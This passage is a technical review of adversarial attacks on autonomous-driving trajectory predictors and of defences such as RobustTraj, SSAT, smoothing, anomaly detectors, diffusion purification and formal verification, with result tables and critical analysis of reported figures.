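so that a small change in the input stays small inside the model. Taken alone, the penalty could encourage the very failure it is meant to prevent, because an encoder that returns the same context for every track makes it exactly zero. Its weight $\beta$ therefore matters. In a test on mini-AgentFormer with the 0.5 m bound, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 increased the clean ADE from 2.29 m to 2.57 m and left the attacked ADE almost unchanged, at 3.76 m and 3.79 m. A weight of 0.01 gave 2.19 m and 3.91 m. Cao and colleagues settled on 0.1.

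The hybrid loss discourages the constant encoder by also training the model on the unaltered scene at every step, through $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(X,Y)$. The clean tracks come from a fixed distribution, while the attacked ones change with the model, so the clean loss stabilises training. It also penalises the model for ignoring the past track.

The last addition is data augmentation: extra training scenes made by altering recorded ones. Adversarial training tends to overfit, and varied, realistic data can reduce this. RobustTraj generates the extra tracks with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a vehicle's motion in terms of position, path curvature and acceleration. For each road user it picks a direction at random (forward, backward, left or right) and searches for controls that minimise

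$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=(X-X_{\text{aug}})\cdot\bar d\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{n-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\lVert X_{\text{aug}}-X_i\rVert+1}.$$

Lowering the first term moves the new track $X_{\text{aug}}$ along the chosen direction $\bar d$. The second term, with weight $\gamma$, keeps the new track away from the tracks $X_i$ of the other $n-1$ road users. A track 9 m away adds a tenth as much to this term as one in the same place. A cap on the total shift keeps each vehicle in its lane.

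The bicycle model constrains only these extra scenes. The attack that follows can still move any coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, so the predictor trains largely on tracks that no car could drive.

### One training step and its price

One step of RobustTraj runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of scenes $(X,Y)$ from the recorded and the augmented data, and choose a starting change $\delta$ within the bound.
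2. Compute the mean latent $\hat Z=\mu_\theta(X+\delta)$, decode it into one path, and measure the squared distance from $Y$.
3. Move $\delta$ in the direction that raises this distance, then clip every coordinate to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 once more.
5. Hold $\delta$ fixed and return to normal sampling. Compute the loss on the attacked tracks, the loss on the clean tracks and the penalty.
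6. Update the parameters to lower
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(X+\delta,Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(X,Y)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Counting passes through the network gives a rough estimate of the extra computation. Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once forwards and once backwards. RobustTraj does this twice for the attack, once for the attacked loss and once for the clean loss. The penalty needs no extra pass because it reuses encodings that the model has already computed. The total is about four times the ordinary computation per batch, or $m+2$ times for an attack of $m$ steps. Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), which therefore took about as much computation as 200 ordinary epochs.

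The true factor could be somewhat lower, because the attack decodes a single path, while the full loss decodes several. It could also be higher, at about eight, if the augmented scenes doubled the length of each epoch. Generating those scenes also requires a separate optimisation. All the extra computation happens during training.

Two attack steps appear to be enough for training. Cao and colleagues used a form of PGD that adapts its step size, so even a short attack can use the whole permitted range. They trained with various numbers of steps, and only the one-step version gave clearly different results. If training had needed the 20 steps they used for testing, the factor would have been about 22.

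### Results on nuScenes

The experiments cover AgentFormer, mini-AgentFormer and Social-GAN, the pedestrian model from *Social GAN*, here applied to nuScenes. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps and full access to the defended model. Using more steps did not increase the error further. All errors are best-of-five.

Cao and colleagues also ran the Zhang attack, which adds limits on speed and acceleration. The table gives ADE in metres, for a bound of 0.5 m and then 1 m. Each defence's clean error differs between the two bounds, which indicates that a separate model was trained for each bound.

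| Predictor | Training | Clean | Unrestricted attack | Zhang attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | Ordinary | 1.86 / 1.86 | 5.09 / 8.57 | 2.62 / 3.34 |
| AgentFormer | Standard adversarial | 2.52 / 2.56 | 3.81 / 6.81 | 2.86 / 3.52 |
| AgentFormer | RobustTraj | 1.91 / 1.95 | 2.73 / 2.86 | 2.14 / 2.21 |
| mini-AgentFormer | Ordinary | 2.05 / 2.05 | 6.86 / 11.53 | 3.24 / 4.61 |
| mini-AgentFormer | Standard adversarial | 2.75 / 2.78 | 5.44 / 9.20 | 3.38 / 4.46 |
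| mini-AgentFormer | RobustTraj | 2.14 / 2.11 | 3.69 / 3.82 | 2.50 / 2.51 |
| Social-GAN | Ordinary | 4.80 / 4.80 | 10.52 / 20.15 | 6.45 / 8.08 |
| Social-GAN | Standard adversarial | 6.43 / 6.55 | 8.34 / 14.63 | 6.99 / 8.66 |
| Social-GAN | RobustTraj | 4.95 / 5.07 | 5.20 / 6.94 | 5.01 / 5.49 |

The paper's headline claim is that RobustTraj performs 46% better under attack and 3% worse on clean data. Both figures come from AgentFormer at the 0.5 m bound, where the attacked error falls from 5.09 to 2.73 (46%) and the clean error rises from 1.86 to 1.91 (2.7%). These changes are fairly typical. Across the three predictors, the attacked error falls by 46% to 51% at 0.5 m and by about two thirds at 1 m, while the clean error rises by 3% to 6%.

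According to the abstract, RobustTraj also performs 21% better under attack than earlier defences. In the results for the unrestricted attack, its advantage was larger. With AgentFormer and the 0.5 m bound, its ADE was 34% lower than the 4.14 m of the best earlier defence. With the 1 m bound, the advantage was 57%, although the figure given in the paper's text is 45%.

Under the Zhang attack with a 0.5 m bound, RobustTraj lowers AgentFormer's attacked error by only 18%, mainly because the attack does less harm to begin with. RobustTraj still removes about 70% of the error the attack adds, close to the 75% it removes for the unrestricted attack. Standard adversarial training does worse than no defence, with an ADE of 2.86 m against 2.62 m, because it loses more clean accuracy than it gains in protection.

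The frequency of attacks affects whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Under the Zhang attack at 0.5 m, the defended AgentFormer's error is 0.48 m lower than the undefended model's on attacked tracks and 0.05 m higher on clean ones, so its average error is lower only if more than about 9% of tracks are under attack. Real attacks are surely much rarer than that, so the case for RobustTraj has to rest on the severity of the errors it prevents.

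RobustTraj is still vulnerable by other measures. Under the unrestricted attack at 1 m, 30% of the ordinary AgentFormer's predictions left the road, and RobustTraj reduced this to 7%. The miss rate, the share of cases in which even the closest of the five predicted futures was a miss, fell from 88% to 51%, compared with 29% for the ordinary model on clean data.

### How far to trust these numbers

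When the bound doubles, AgentFormer's error under attack rises only from 2.73 m to 2.86 m, and mini-AgentFormer's rises slightly more. Such small increases can be a sign of gradient masking, but they could also arise here because the model tested at 1 m was trained at 1 m. Social-GAN's error rises further, from 5.20 m to 6.94 m. The reported tests include neither of the obvious checks for masking, which are a black-box search and an attack at a larger bound than the model was trained with.

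The main test attack is the deterministic attack used in training, run for more steps, so it searches for the same weakness that the training repaired. A harder test would average the gradient over many sampled latents, or target the futures that the mean latent does not represent. The Zhang attack was not used in training, but like the training attack, it moves positions directly and keeps the recorded future as the target. Its loose limits also allow some tracks that no car could drive. The experiments include no attack on acceleration and steering, so it is unclear how much RobustTraj helps against tracks that a real car could follow.

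Best-of-five errors also don't reflect shifts in probability, as in the junction example, so an attack might still make the defended model assign a low probability to a likely turn without raising the reported error.

### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues ran the ablation on mini-AgentFormer, adding the parts one at a time. These are the ADEs in metres for the 0.5 m and 1 m bounds.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
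|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 / 2.05 | 6.86 / 11.53 |
| Deterministic attack only | 2.61 / 2.55 | 3.88 / 4.35 |
| + encoder penalty | 2.29 / 2.31 | 3.76 / 4.28 |
| + clean loss | 2.23 / 2.19 | 3.71 / 3.83 |
| + augmentation | 2.14 / 2.11 | 3.69 / 3.82 |

The deterministic attack accounts for more than 90% of the total reduction in error under attack at both bounds. The other parts mostly recover clean accuracy, and the encoder penalty recovers the most. The clean loss also noticeably reduces error under attack at 1 m. Augmentation lowers error under attack by 1 or 2 cm, a difference too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

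After adversarial training, mini-AgentFormer's clean error is 3% to 4% above the ordinary model's with augmentation, and would be 7% to 9% above it without. The ordinary model apparently trained on the recorded scenes alone. Extra realistic scenes might have improved that model too, in which case making the model robust increases clean error by more than the comparison suggests. Training the ordinary model on the augmented data would be an easy way to check.

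### The planner test

Cao and colleagues connected AgentFormer to a planner to test whether lower prediction error prevents accidents. The planner samples candidate paths along the road and uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan for the next few seconds of driving and carries out only the start of it. In the closed-loop simulation, the self-driving vehicle replanned as it drove, while the other road users replayed their recorded motion.

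To mislead a whole series of predictions with one track, the attack maximises the sum of the errors over $L_p$ successive moments,

$$\sum_{t=-L_p}^{0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(X_{\text{adv}}(t),\,Y(t)\big),$$

with a bound of 1 m. It also averages over random variation, which makes it a somewhat broader attack than the one used in training.

The attacks led to 10 collisions with the ordinary AgentFormer and none with the RobustTraj version, which is the basis for the claim that the method reduces serious accidents under attack by 100%. In one scene illustrated in the paper, the car still crashed when using an earlier defence that combined training on attacked tracks with smoothing.

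The percentage is based on ten cases, and Cao and colleagues do not state how many scenes they attacked to obtain them. Ten collisions in 20 scenes would mean a much higher risk than ten in 1,000. Even if the ten are a fair sample of the scenes in which the ordinary model crashes, ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a defended model that still crashes in about a quarter of such scenes.

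If Cao and colleagues picked the ten scenes because the ordinary model led to crashes in them, the test could show that those crashes disappeared, but not whether the defended model leads to crashes in other scenes where the ordinary one is safe. The claim also includes driving off the road, which the planner test doesn't count separately. The planner test is good evidence that better predictions can prevent attack-induced crashes, but only weak evidence of how often they do so.

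### Replications and successors

Cao and colleagues link to their code from the project's website, which should make the work easier to replicate, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have replicated it independently. There also appears to be no paper from 2025 or 2026 that applies the same min-max scheme to a newer multi-modal trajectory predictor.

Recent papers suggest that few people have built on RobustTraj. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists its combination of augmentation and adversarial training beside only two other kinds of defence, one of them a semi-supervised form of adversarial training. The review also notes that much of the research still concentrates on white-box attacks. In their 2026 smoothing study, Schumann and colleagues mention a recent method for detecting attacked tracks and describe systematic defences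 beyond it as largely unexplored, which slightly understates RobustTraj's contribution.

The most similar method is MA2T, which is for end-to-end driving models, single trainable systems that turn camera images into a driving plan. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, use the same min-max form but apply it to the whole system. In UniAD, one of the models they trained, they add adversarial noise to the inputs of five modules: tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction (which areas of the road will be taken) and planning. The attack chooses all the noise together to raise the sum of the modules' losses, because attacking each module's loss separately could produce changes that work against one another.

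One module's loss may dominate when the losses are summed. MA2T therefore tracks how quickly each loss is falling and gives more weight to modules whose losses are falling more slowly, using a running average to prevent abrupt swings. It also fine-tunes a model already trained to drive, because adversarial training from scratch would take too long. RobustTraj needs roughly four times as much computation per batch as standard training, which is manageable for a predictor that takes short lists of coordinates as input, but much less so for a system that processes camera images.

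In its abstract, MA2T reports improvements of 5 to 10 percentage points over common adversarial training methods on nuScenes, against both white-box and black-box attacks, and greater resilience in the CARLA driving simulator. These results do not confirm RobustTraj's because MA2T uses a different kind of attack. Its noise at the motion-prediction module changes internal features instead of a car's positions, so the bound on that noise is not a distance in metres. The attack also targets the combined loss of the whole system, not the error of a predicted path.

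## Which other training and input-cleaning defences have been tried?

RobustTraj trains largely on tracks that no car could drive. Researchers have also tried training on attacks that a car could drive, changing the predictor's architecture, smoothing the incoming tracks, and detecting attacked tracks before the planner acts on them.

### Training on drivable attacks

In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues used AdvDO to generate the training attacks, so every altered track came from plausible acceleration and steering. They trained two copies of the map-based AgentFormer on nuScenes with plain adversarial training, one on these attacks and the other on the Zhang attack.

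| Measure | Ordinary training | Trained on the Zhang attack | Trained on AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE under the Zhang attack (m) | 2.34 | 2.72 | 2.42 |
| ADE under AdvDO (m) | 3.39 | 2.81 | 2.54 |
| Miss rate, clean | 28.2% | 37.8% | 35.1% |
| Miss rate under AdvDO | 44.0% | 42.2% | 36.4% |
| Off-road rate, clean | 4.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Off-road rate under AdvDO | 10.4% | 13.8% | 8.9% |

Training on AdvDO lowered the error under AdvDO by 25%. Cao and colleagues report a 54% gain, which matches the share of the error added by AdvDO that training removed (0.85 m of 1.56 m). The model trained on the Zhang attack did worse than the AdvDO-trained model on every measure, even against the Zhang attack itself. Cao and colleagues suspect that the unrealistic tracks in the Zhang attack caused this.

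This training raised the off-road rate by 3.4 percentage points on clean tracks and lowered it by only 1.5 points under attack, so it would reduce off-road predictions overall only if attackers altered more than about two thirds of all tracks. Neither copy beat the ordinary model against the Zhang attack.

The same study suggests how much RobustTraj's clean error may depend on extra training scenes that the ordinary model never saw. Cao and colleagues generated similar scenes and added them to AgentFormer's ordinary training, which reduced clean ADE from 1.83 m to 1.69 m, or about 8%. If the ordinary AgentFormer in the RobustTraj experiments improved by the same proportion, its clean ADE would be about 1.72 m. RobustTraj's 1.91 m would then be 11% worse, instead of the reported 3%.

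### Giving the model labels for the manoeuvre

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives labels for adversarial training from knowledge of how people drive. Image classifiers already have class labels that stay correct under attack, but trajectory predictors have only a path in metres. The method, SSAT, starts from LaneGCN, a neural network that combines vehicle tracks with a graph of the lanes. An encoder compresses LaneGCN's 128 features into ten numbers, which a decoder turns into a predicted path.

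Three of the ten numbers describe whether the car goes straight, moves left or moves right. One describes the time headway, the time between the car in front passing a point and this car passing it. Jiao and colleagues chose headway over speed because headway is a fairly stable feature of how someone drives. The other six hold everything else about the track.

This design is an adversarial autoencoder. "Adversarial" refers to training networks against each other, as in a GAN, not to attacks on the input. For each group of numbers, a small discriminator network learns to distinguish the encoder's output from random draws from a chosen distribution, which is categorical for the manoeuvre, log-normal for the headway and normal for the rest. The encoder learns to produce output that the discriminators can't distinguish from those draws, which gives each group a suitable overall distribution without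 anyone specifying the right value for a particular scene.

Right values exist for only some scenes. Headway needs a car in front, and a manoeuvre label needs a clear intention over a long enough track. Where labels exist, the encoder also has to reproduce them under attack, through the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{semi}}=-\sum_{c=1}^{3} g_c\log z_c+(g_{\text{lon}}-z_{\text{lon}})^2,$$

where $g$ is the true value and $z$ the encoder's output on the attacked track. The method is semi-supervised because scenes without these labels still train the model, through the discriminators and the recorded future.

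In each training scene, PGD alters one vehicle's track. If the resulting prediction error exceeds a threshold, the model trains on that scene. If the attack has also changed the predicted manoeuvre, the label loss gets a higher weight, so the model learns to predict the manoeuvre correctly before it refines the path.

Jiao and colleagues tested SSAT on Argoverse 1, Argoverse 2 and Apolloscape against attacks that raised ADE, pushed the prediction sideways or pushed it forwards. SSAT cut the error under the ADE attack by 26% to 41%, under the sideways attack by 58% to 73%, and under the forward attack by 53% to 63%. The paper's text gives the range as 32% to 73%, which leaves out the weakest result, a 26% fall from 3.93 m to 2.90 m on Apolloscape.

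Clean ADE rose by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. The 22% probably understates the increase, because it is measured from a clean ADE of 1.43 m. Jiao and colleagues give 1.32 m for LaneGCN elsewhere and note that the autoencoder's compression reduces accuracy somewhat. Measured from 1.32 m, SSAT's 1.75 m is a rise of 33%. Jiao and colleagues' supplement shows that the clean miss rate on Argoverse 1 rose from 53% to 62–64%, depending on the training attack.

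Adding MixUp, which here blended attacked training scenes with clean ones, recovered some clean accuracy. On Argoverse 1, the semantic method with MixUp had a clean ADE of 1.64 m and an ADE of 3.73 m under the ADE attack. Standard adversarial training had 1.67 m and 3.79 m, so the semantic method improved attacked ADE by only 0.06 m at similar clean accuracy. The improvement was larger on the other two datasets, at 0.34 m and 0.51 m.

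### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

An attacker may pursue a different goal from the one the designers trained against. Jiao and colleagues therefore trained separate models on each of three attacks and tested every model on all three. Each cell below gives the errors in metres for standard adversarial training, SSAT without its labels, and full SSAT, in that order.

| Attack used in training | ADE attack | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
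|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 3.76 / 3.48 / 3.24 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 2.66 / 1.49 / 1.45 |
| Sideways | 4.28 / 4.11 / 4.02 | 0.59 / 0.69 / 0.59 | 3.01 / 2.54 / 2.52 |
| Forward | 3.33 / 3.40 / 3.28 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.52 | 1.64 / 1.49 / 1.30 |

Full SSAT is best or equal best in every cell, but the labels often add little. After training on the ADE attack, the error under the forward attack falls from 2.66 m to 1.49 m without labels and to 1.45 m with them, so most of that gain must come from the compressed, regularised code.

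The choice of training attack can matter as much as the choice of method. Standard training on the forward attack gives an error of 3.33 m under the ADE attack, which is lower than the error from standard training on the ADE attack itself. Training on the forward attack could therefore be an easy first improvement.

The supplement adds an attack on FDE and another on the sum of absolute errors, and raises the deviation limit from 1 m to 1.5 m. SSAT again beat standard adversarial training, whichever attack each had trained on. These are all PGD attacks on positions with the recorded future as the target, so the tests don't cover drivable or black-box attacks. The supplement also lists a PGD limit of 0.2 or 0.3 for the main attacks, without a unit. If the unit is metres, those attacks used well under half of the stated 1 m limit. SSAT's training loss compares a single predicted path with the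 recorded one, and the results don't show whether several predicted futures would stay accurate under attack.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a simpler architectural change, giving the predictor a map, because a model with a map should depend less on the track. Their nuScenes results for Trajectron++ don't support this reasoning, since the attack added 3.42 m to ADE without a map and 4.12 m with one. Error under attack was still lower with the map, but only because the map reduced the clean error by more than this 0.70 m difference. In the AdvDO study, a map reduced the added error, but by at most 0.16 m.

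*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* also lists a defence that uses a causal inference technique called total direct effect inference. This generally means subtracting the model's output for a counterfactual input from its output for the real one.

### Noisy training tracks and smoothed inputs

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their attacked tracks change acceleration far more often than normal ones, and they built two defences on this pattern. For data augmentation, they added random shifts, within the same limits as the attack, to half of the training tracks and doubled the maximum number of training iterations. They decided against adversarial training because of the resources it requires and because it might not carry over from one attack goal to another.

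Random shifts are a weak substitute for an attack. An Apolloscape track has six positions, or 12 coordinates, so on average only about a quarter of a random shift's length lies along the direction that raises the error fastest. Half the time, that component points the opposite way and lowers the error.

The other defence smooths the track by replacing each position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

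$$s'_i=\tfrac13\,(s_{i-1}+s_i+s_{i+1}).$$

If an attacker shifts successive positions 30 cm left, then right, then left, the filter cuts each shift to 10 cm. If the attacker shifts every position 30 cm to the left, the filter removes nothing. It also leaves a steady sideways drift unchanged, because the mean of shifts of 10, 20 and 30 cm is 20 cm, the same as the middle shift.

The newest position has no successor, so the formula leaves it unchanged. This is a weakness because predictors rely heavily on a car's latest state. When Cao and colleagues kept this state fixed in the AdvDO attack, AgentFormer's ADE under attack was 2.23 m instead of 3.39 m.

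Zhang and colleagues tested FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on Apolloscape and averaged the change in error over their six measures. Combining augmentation with smoothing, in both training and use, cut the error under attack by 26% (28% according to the paper's introduction) and raised the error on clean data by 11%. Augmentation alone cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, while smoothing suited FQA, which depends mainly on the last two positions.

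Smoothing can also be added to a trained predictor without retraining it. This cut the error under attack by only 13% and raised the error on clean inputs by 28%, because the predictor had not been trained on smoothed tracks.

The combined defence helped in the fake lane change described earlier. It reduced GRIP++'s average leftward error from 1.27 m to 0.91 m and the braking the self-driving vehicle needed from 12 m/s² to 6 m/s². The defence failed in a scene where the attacker hid a real lane change. The attacked track was smooth for most of its length, and the vehicle recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds late.

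### How well do filters withstand an informed attacker?

In the RobustTraj paper, Cao and colleagues argue, citing other work, that augmentation and smoothing are less effective against adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues had already argued that smoothing relies on the physical shape of a track, not on hiding gradients, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the filter's gradient. They also ran the defence inside every step of their attack, so the 26% already applies to an attacker who knows the defence.

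The filter doesn't mask gradients, but an informed attacker can still choose slow drifts that pass through it. Jiao and colleagues later tested the defences on LaneGCN, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and also found small benefits. Smoothing at both training and test time cut ADE under the ADE attack by 2% to 10% across the three datasets. Smoothing only at test time cut it by 11% to 22%, but raised ADE on clean inputs by 16% to 56%. Random augmentation increased the error under the forward attack on Argoverse 2 from 3.17 m to 4.24 m.

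So there is fairly good evidence that filters give limited protection against an informed attacker. It is unclear how much of their protection an attacker removes by adapting, because neither study tests the same filter against both informed and uninformed attackers.

### Recognising an attacked track

A robust predictor can at best return a good path, without warning that someone is trying to mislead the vehicle. A detector can give that warning, and the planner could then leave more room around the suspicious car or allow for every path it could physically take. In their supplement, Jiao and colleagues propose using a robust predictor for flagged tracks and the ordinary one for the rest. The vehicle would then lose clean accuracy only on normal tracks that the detector flags by mistake.

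Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that flags a track when the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. The rule worked better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on the size and direction of the acceleration. It caught 88% of attacked tracks and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. Smoothing only the flagged tracks reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the clean error by 6%. These changes are close to what one would expect from applying the same filter less often, since 88% of the 13% reduction from smoothing every track is about 11%, and 27% of the corresponding 28% increase is about 8%.

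A false-alarm rate of 27% rules out any drastic response. If one track in 1,000 were under attack, which is surely too high for ordinary traffic, the detector would raise about 270 false alarms for every attack. With ten normal cars nearby and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 96%. Smoothing a track by mistake does modest harm, but braking by mistake could cause the rear-end collision that the attacker wanted. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose by driving unsteadily.

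Later detectors learn what normal driving looks like. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, propose two. Their supervised detector uses contrastive learning, which places normal tracks close together in an internal representation and attacked tracks far from them. It needs labelled attacks. Their unsupervised detector compresses and reconstructs a track, and treats a large reconstruction error

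$$s(X)=\lVert X-D(\mathrm{Enc}(X))\rVert$$

as a sign of an anomaly, where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. They evaluated their detectors on both random and sideways attacks to see whether detection carries over to patterns absent from training.

Fan, Wang and Li (2024) also proposed an unsupervised detector for attacks on trajectory prediction. Schumann and colleagues, in their 2026 smoothing study, single out a detector by Fan and colleagues as one that could keep a self-driving vehicle from being misled.

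Drivable attacks are harder to detect. Yin and colleagues designed SA-Attack to produce feasible tracks that join the recorded future smoothly, so a rule that flags unsteady acceleration would probably be less effective against it. Schumann and colleagues chose their own attack partly because simple filters can't easily detect it. An attacker who knows a learned detector can also include its score $s$ in the search by maximising $E-\lambda\,s(X+\delta)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much stealth matters. A fair test of a detector would include such an attack and report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

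### Cleaning tracks with a diffusion model

A learned cleaner tries to turn an attacked input back into a normal one. Diffusion purification, which researchers developed mainly for images, does this in two stages. It first mixes the input $X'$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$X_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,X'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A diffusion model trained on clean data then removes the noise step by step. The noise should drown the attack, and the model should restore only what is typical of clean data.

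The amount of noise is hard to choose because too little leaves the attack in place and too much erases the input. *NADD* (2026) uses the term purification error for a clean-looking result that belongs to the wrong class, and illustrates it with data clustered around 1 and −1. If the noise stage scales a sample at 1 to 0.7 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, the sample lands below zero about one time in six. The model may well then move it to the cluster at −1. The equivalent for a car that has begun to slow for a left turn would be a cleaned track that goes straight on.

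*FlowPure* (2025) explains that guided purification keeps the result close to the original input. This should reduce purification errors, but overly strong guidance would also preserve the attack. Another variant, ADBM, adds adversarial noise when training the diffusion model.

Purification is also hard to test, because the attacker's gradient has to pass through a long chain of random steps. DiffHammer is an adaptive attack that finds and exploits vulnerable paths through the cleaning process. *FlowPure* describes it as stronger than earlier tests, so the robustness figures from those tests were probably too high.

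A black-box attack avoids the gradient problem. *DTP-Attack* reports success rates of 41% to 81% in changing the apparent manoeuvre, with shifts below 0.45 m. Against a randomised cleaner, the attack would have to repeat its queries, because the same track could succeed once and then fail.

Tests of purification on attacked vehicle tracks are hard to find, although Bahari and colleagues use a diffusion denoiser inside a certified pedestrian predictor. Success on images may not carry over to vehicle tracks, because purification relies on attacked inputs being unlike clean data. A drivable attack is designed to look like ordinary driving, so the purification model may leave it mostly unchanged.

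### The results side by side

In the rows with three values, the values are for Argoverse 1, Argoverse 2 and Apolloscape, in that order, and the errors are ADE in metres. SSAT and the defences compared with it all use LaneGCN.

| Defence | Predictor and data | Attack | Attacked error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on AdvDO | AgentFormer with map, nuScenes | AdvDO | ADE 3.39 → 2.54 m | Miss rate 28.2% → 35.1% |
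| Augmentation and smoothing | Three predictors, Apolloscape | Zhang attack, 1 m | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing at test time | Three predictors, Apolloscape | Zhang attack, 1 m | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing of flagged tracks | Three predictors, Apolloscape | Zhang attack, 1 m | −12% | +6% |
| None | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 5.17 / 4.52 / 3.93 | 1.43 / 0.79 / 1.78 |
| Smoothing in training and use | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 4.67 / 4.32 / 3.86 | 1.50 / 0.83 / 2.11 |
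| Smoothing at test time | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 4.32 / 3.51 / 3.49 | 1.68 / 1.23 / 2.07 |
| Random augmentation | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 4.62 / 3.52 / 3.84 | 1.54 / 0.97 / 2.01 |
| Standard adversarial training | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 3.79 / 3.67 / 3.68 | 1.67 / 1.06 / 1.87 |
| SSAT | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 3.51 / 2.67 / 2.90 | 1.75 / 1.20 / 1.87 |
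| SSAT with MixUp | LaneGCN, three datasets | ADE attack, 1 m | 3.73 / 3.33 / 3.17 | 1.64 / 1.07 / 1.86 |

The LaneGCN rows can be compared with one another within each dataset. For adversarial training and SSAT, they average over models trained on each of the three attacks, so they mix results for attacks a model was trained on with results for attacks it was not. The percentages from Zhang and colleagues can be compared with one another, but not with the LaneGCN rows, even on Apolloscape, because they average six error measures over three other predictors. The AdvDO row cannot be compared with any other row, or with RobustTraj's results for AgentFormer on nuScenes. RobustTraj was tested against a stronger attack, which did not have to produce drivable tracks.

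## Can a predictor be verified without changing it?

The defences so far resisted the attacks that researchers tried, which proves nothing about other attacks. Verification aims to prove that no permitted change to the past tracks can make the unchanged base model badly wrong. For a predictor $f$ that returns a single path, the statement to prove is

$$D\big(f(X'),Y\big)\le s\quad\text{for every } X' \text{ with } \lVert X'-X\rVert_\infty\le r,$$

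where $D$ is an error such as ADE and $s$ is the largest acceptable error.

### Exact verification

Many networks alternate linear layers with ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit follows one of two linear rules. Once the rule for every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear and its worst case is easy to find. An exact verifier has to cover every possible combination of rules.

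Constraint solvers such as Reluplex search through the combinations and discard impossible ones. Mixed-integer programming represents each choice by a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=z$, and $a=0$ forces $y=0$. Given enough time, the solver either proves the statement or finds a track that violates it, but $n$ undecided units allow up to $2^n$ combinations of $a$ values.

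Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) applied this method to a small highway motion predictor in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*. The predictor takes 84 numbers describing the vehicle, its neighbours and the road, and outputs a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) over the vehicle's possible sideways velocities and forward accelerations. They wanted to prove that the predictor never suggests a high leftward velocity when another vehicle is on the left.

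| Layers × neurons per layer | Highest leftward velocity (m/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 min |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 min |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 h |
| 4 × 60 | Not found | Time-out |

For the largest network, the solver could still prove in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. The networks had the same training data, but only some satisfied the safety requirement.

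These proofs cover a whole class of traffic situations, rather than only small changes to one recorded track. But they limit only the mean of the predicted distribution, and a low mean does not rule out a dangerous but unlikely future. For example, a mixture that gives 90% probability to staying in lane and 10% to moving left at 5 m/s has a mean leftward speed of only 0.5 m/s. The largest network also had only 240 neurons in its layers, while current predictors can have millions of parameters.

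### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation is much cheaper. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input coordinate and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. For a linear layer, as *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains, positive and negative weights need separate treatment. The lowest possible output pairs each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest:

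$$y_i^{\min}=b_i+\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0}w_{ij}\,x_j^{\min}+\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}<0}w_{ij}\,x_j^{\max}.$$

Swapping the lowest and highest input values gives the highest possible output. The last layer gives a range for every predicted coordinate. The proof succeeds if the worst path within those ranges has an error below $s$.

Interval propagation gives valid ranges, but they are often too wide. Suppose a pedestrian walks along a line, and an attacker may shift both her previous position $x_1$ and her latest position $x_2$ by up to 10 cm. A network computes her movement per step, $v=x_2-x_1$, which can change by up to 20 cm. If a later layer computes $x_2-v$, the result is just $x_1$, which can change by only 10 cm. Interval propagation treats $x_2$ and $v$ as unrelated and gives 30 cm. Such errors can occur many times in a deep network, so the method may fail to verify a predictor that is robust.

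Linear bound propagation avoids this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. It is still loose for ReLU units whose input may be positive or negative. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) gives an example in which the input ranges from −0.04 to 0.09. The upper bound is a straight line between the two ends of the ReLU curve, so at an input of zero it allows an output of 0.028 when the true output is zero. Splitting the unit into a positive and a negative case removes the error but doubles the number of cases.

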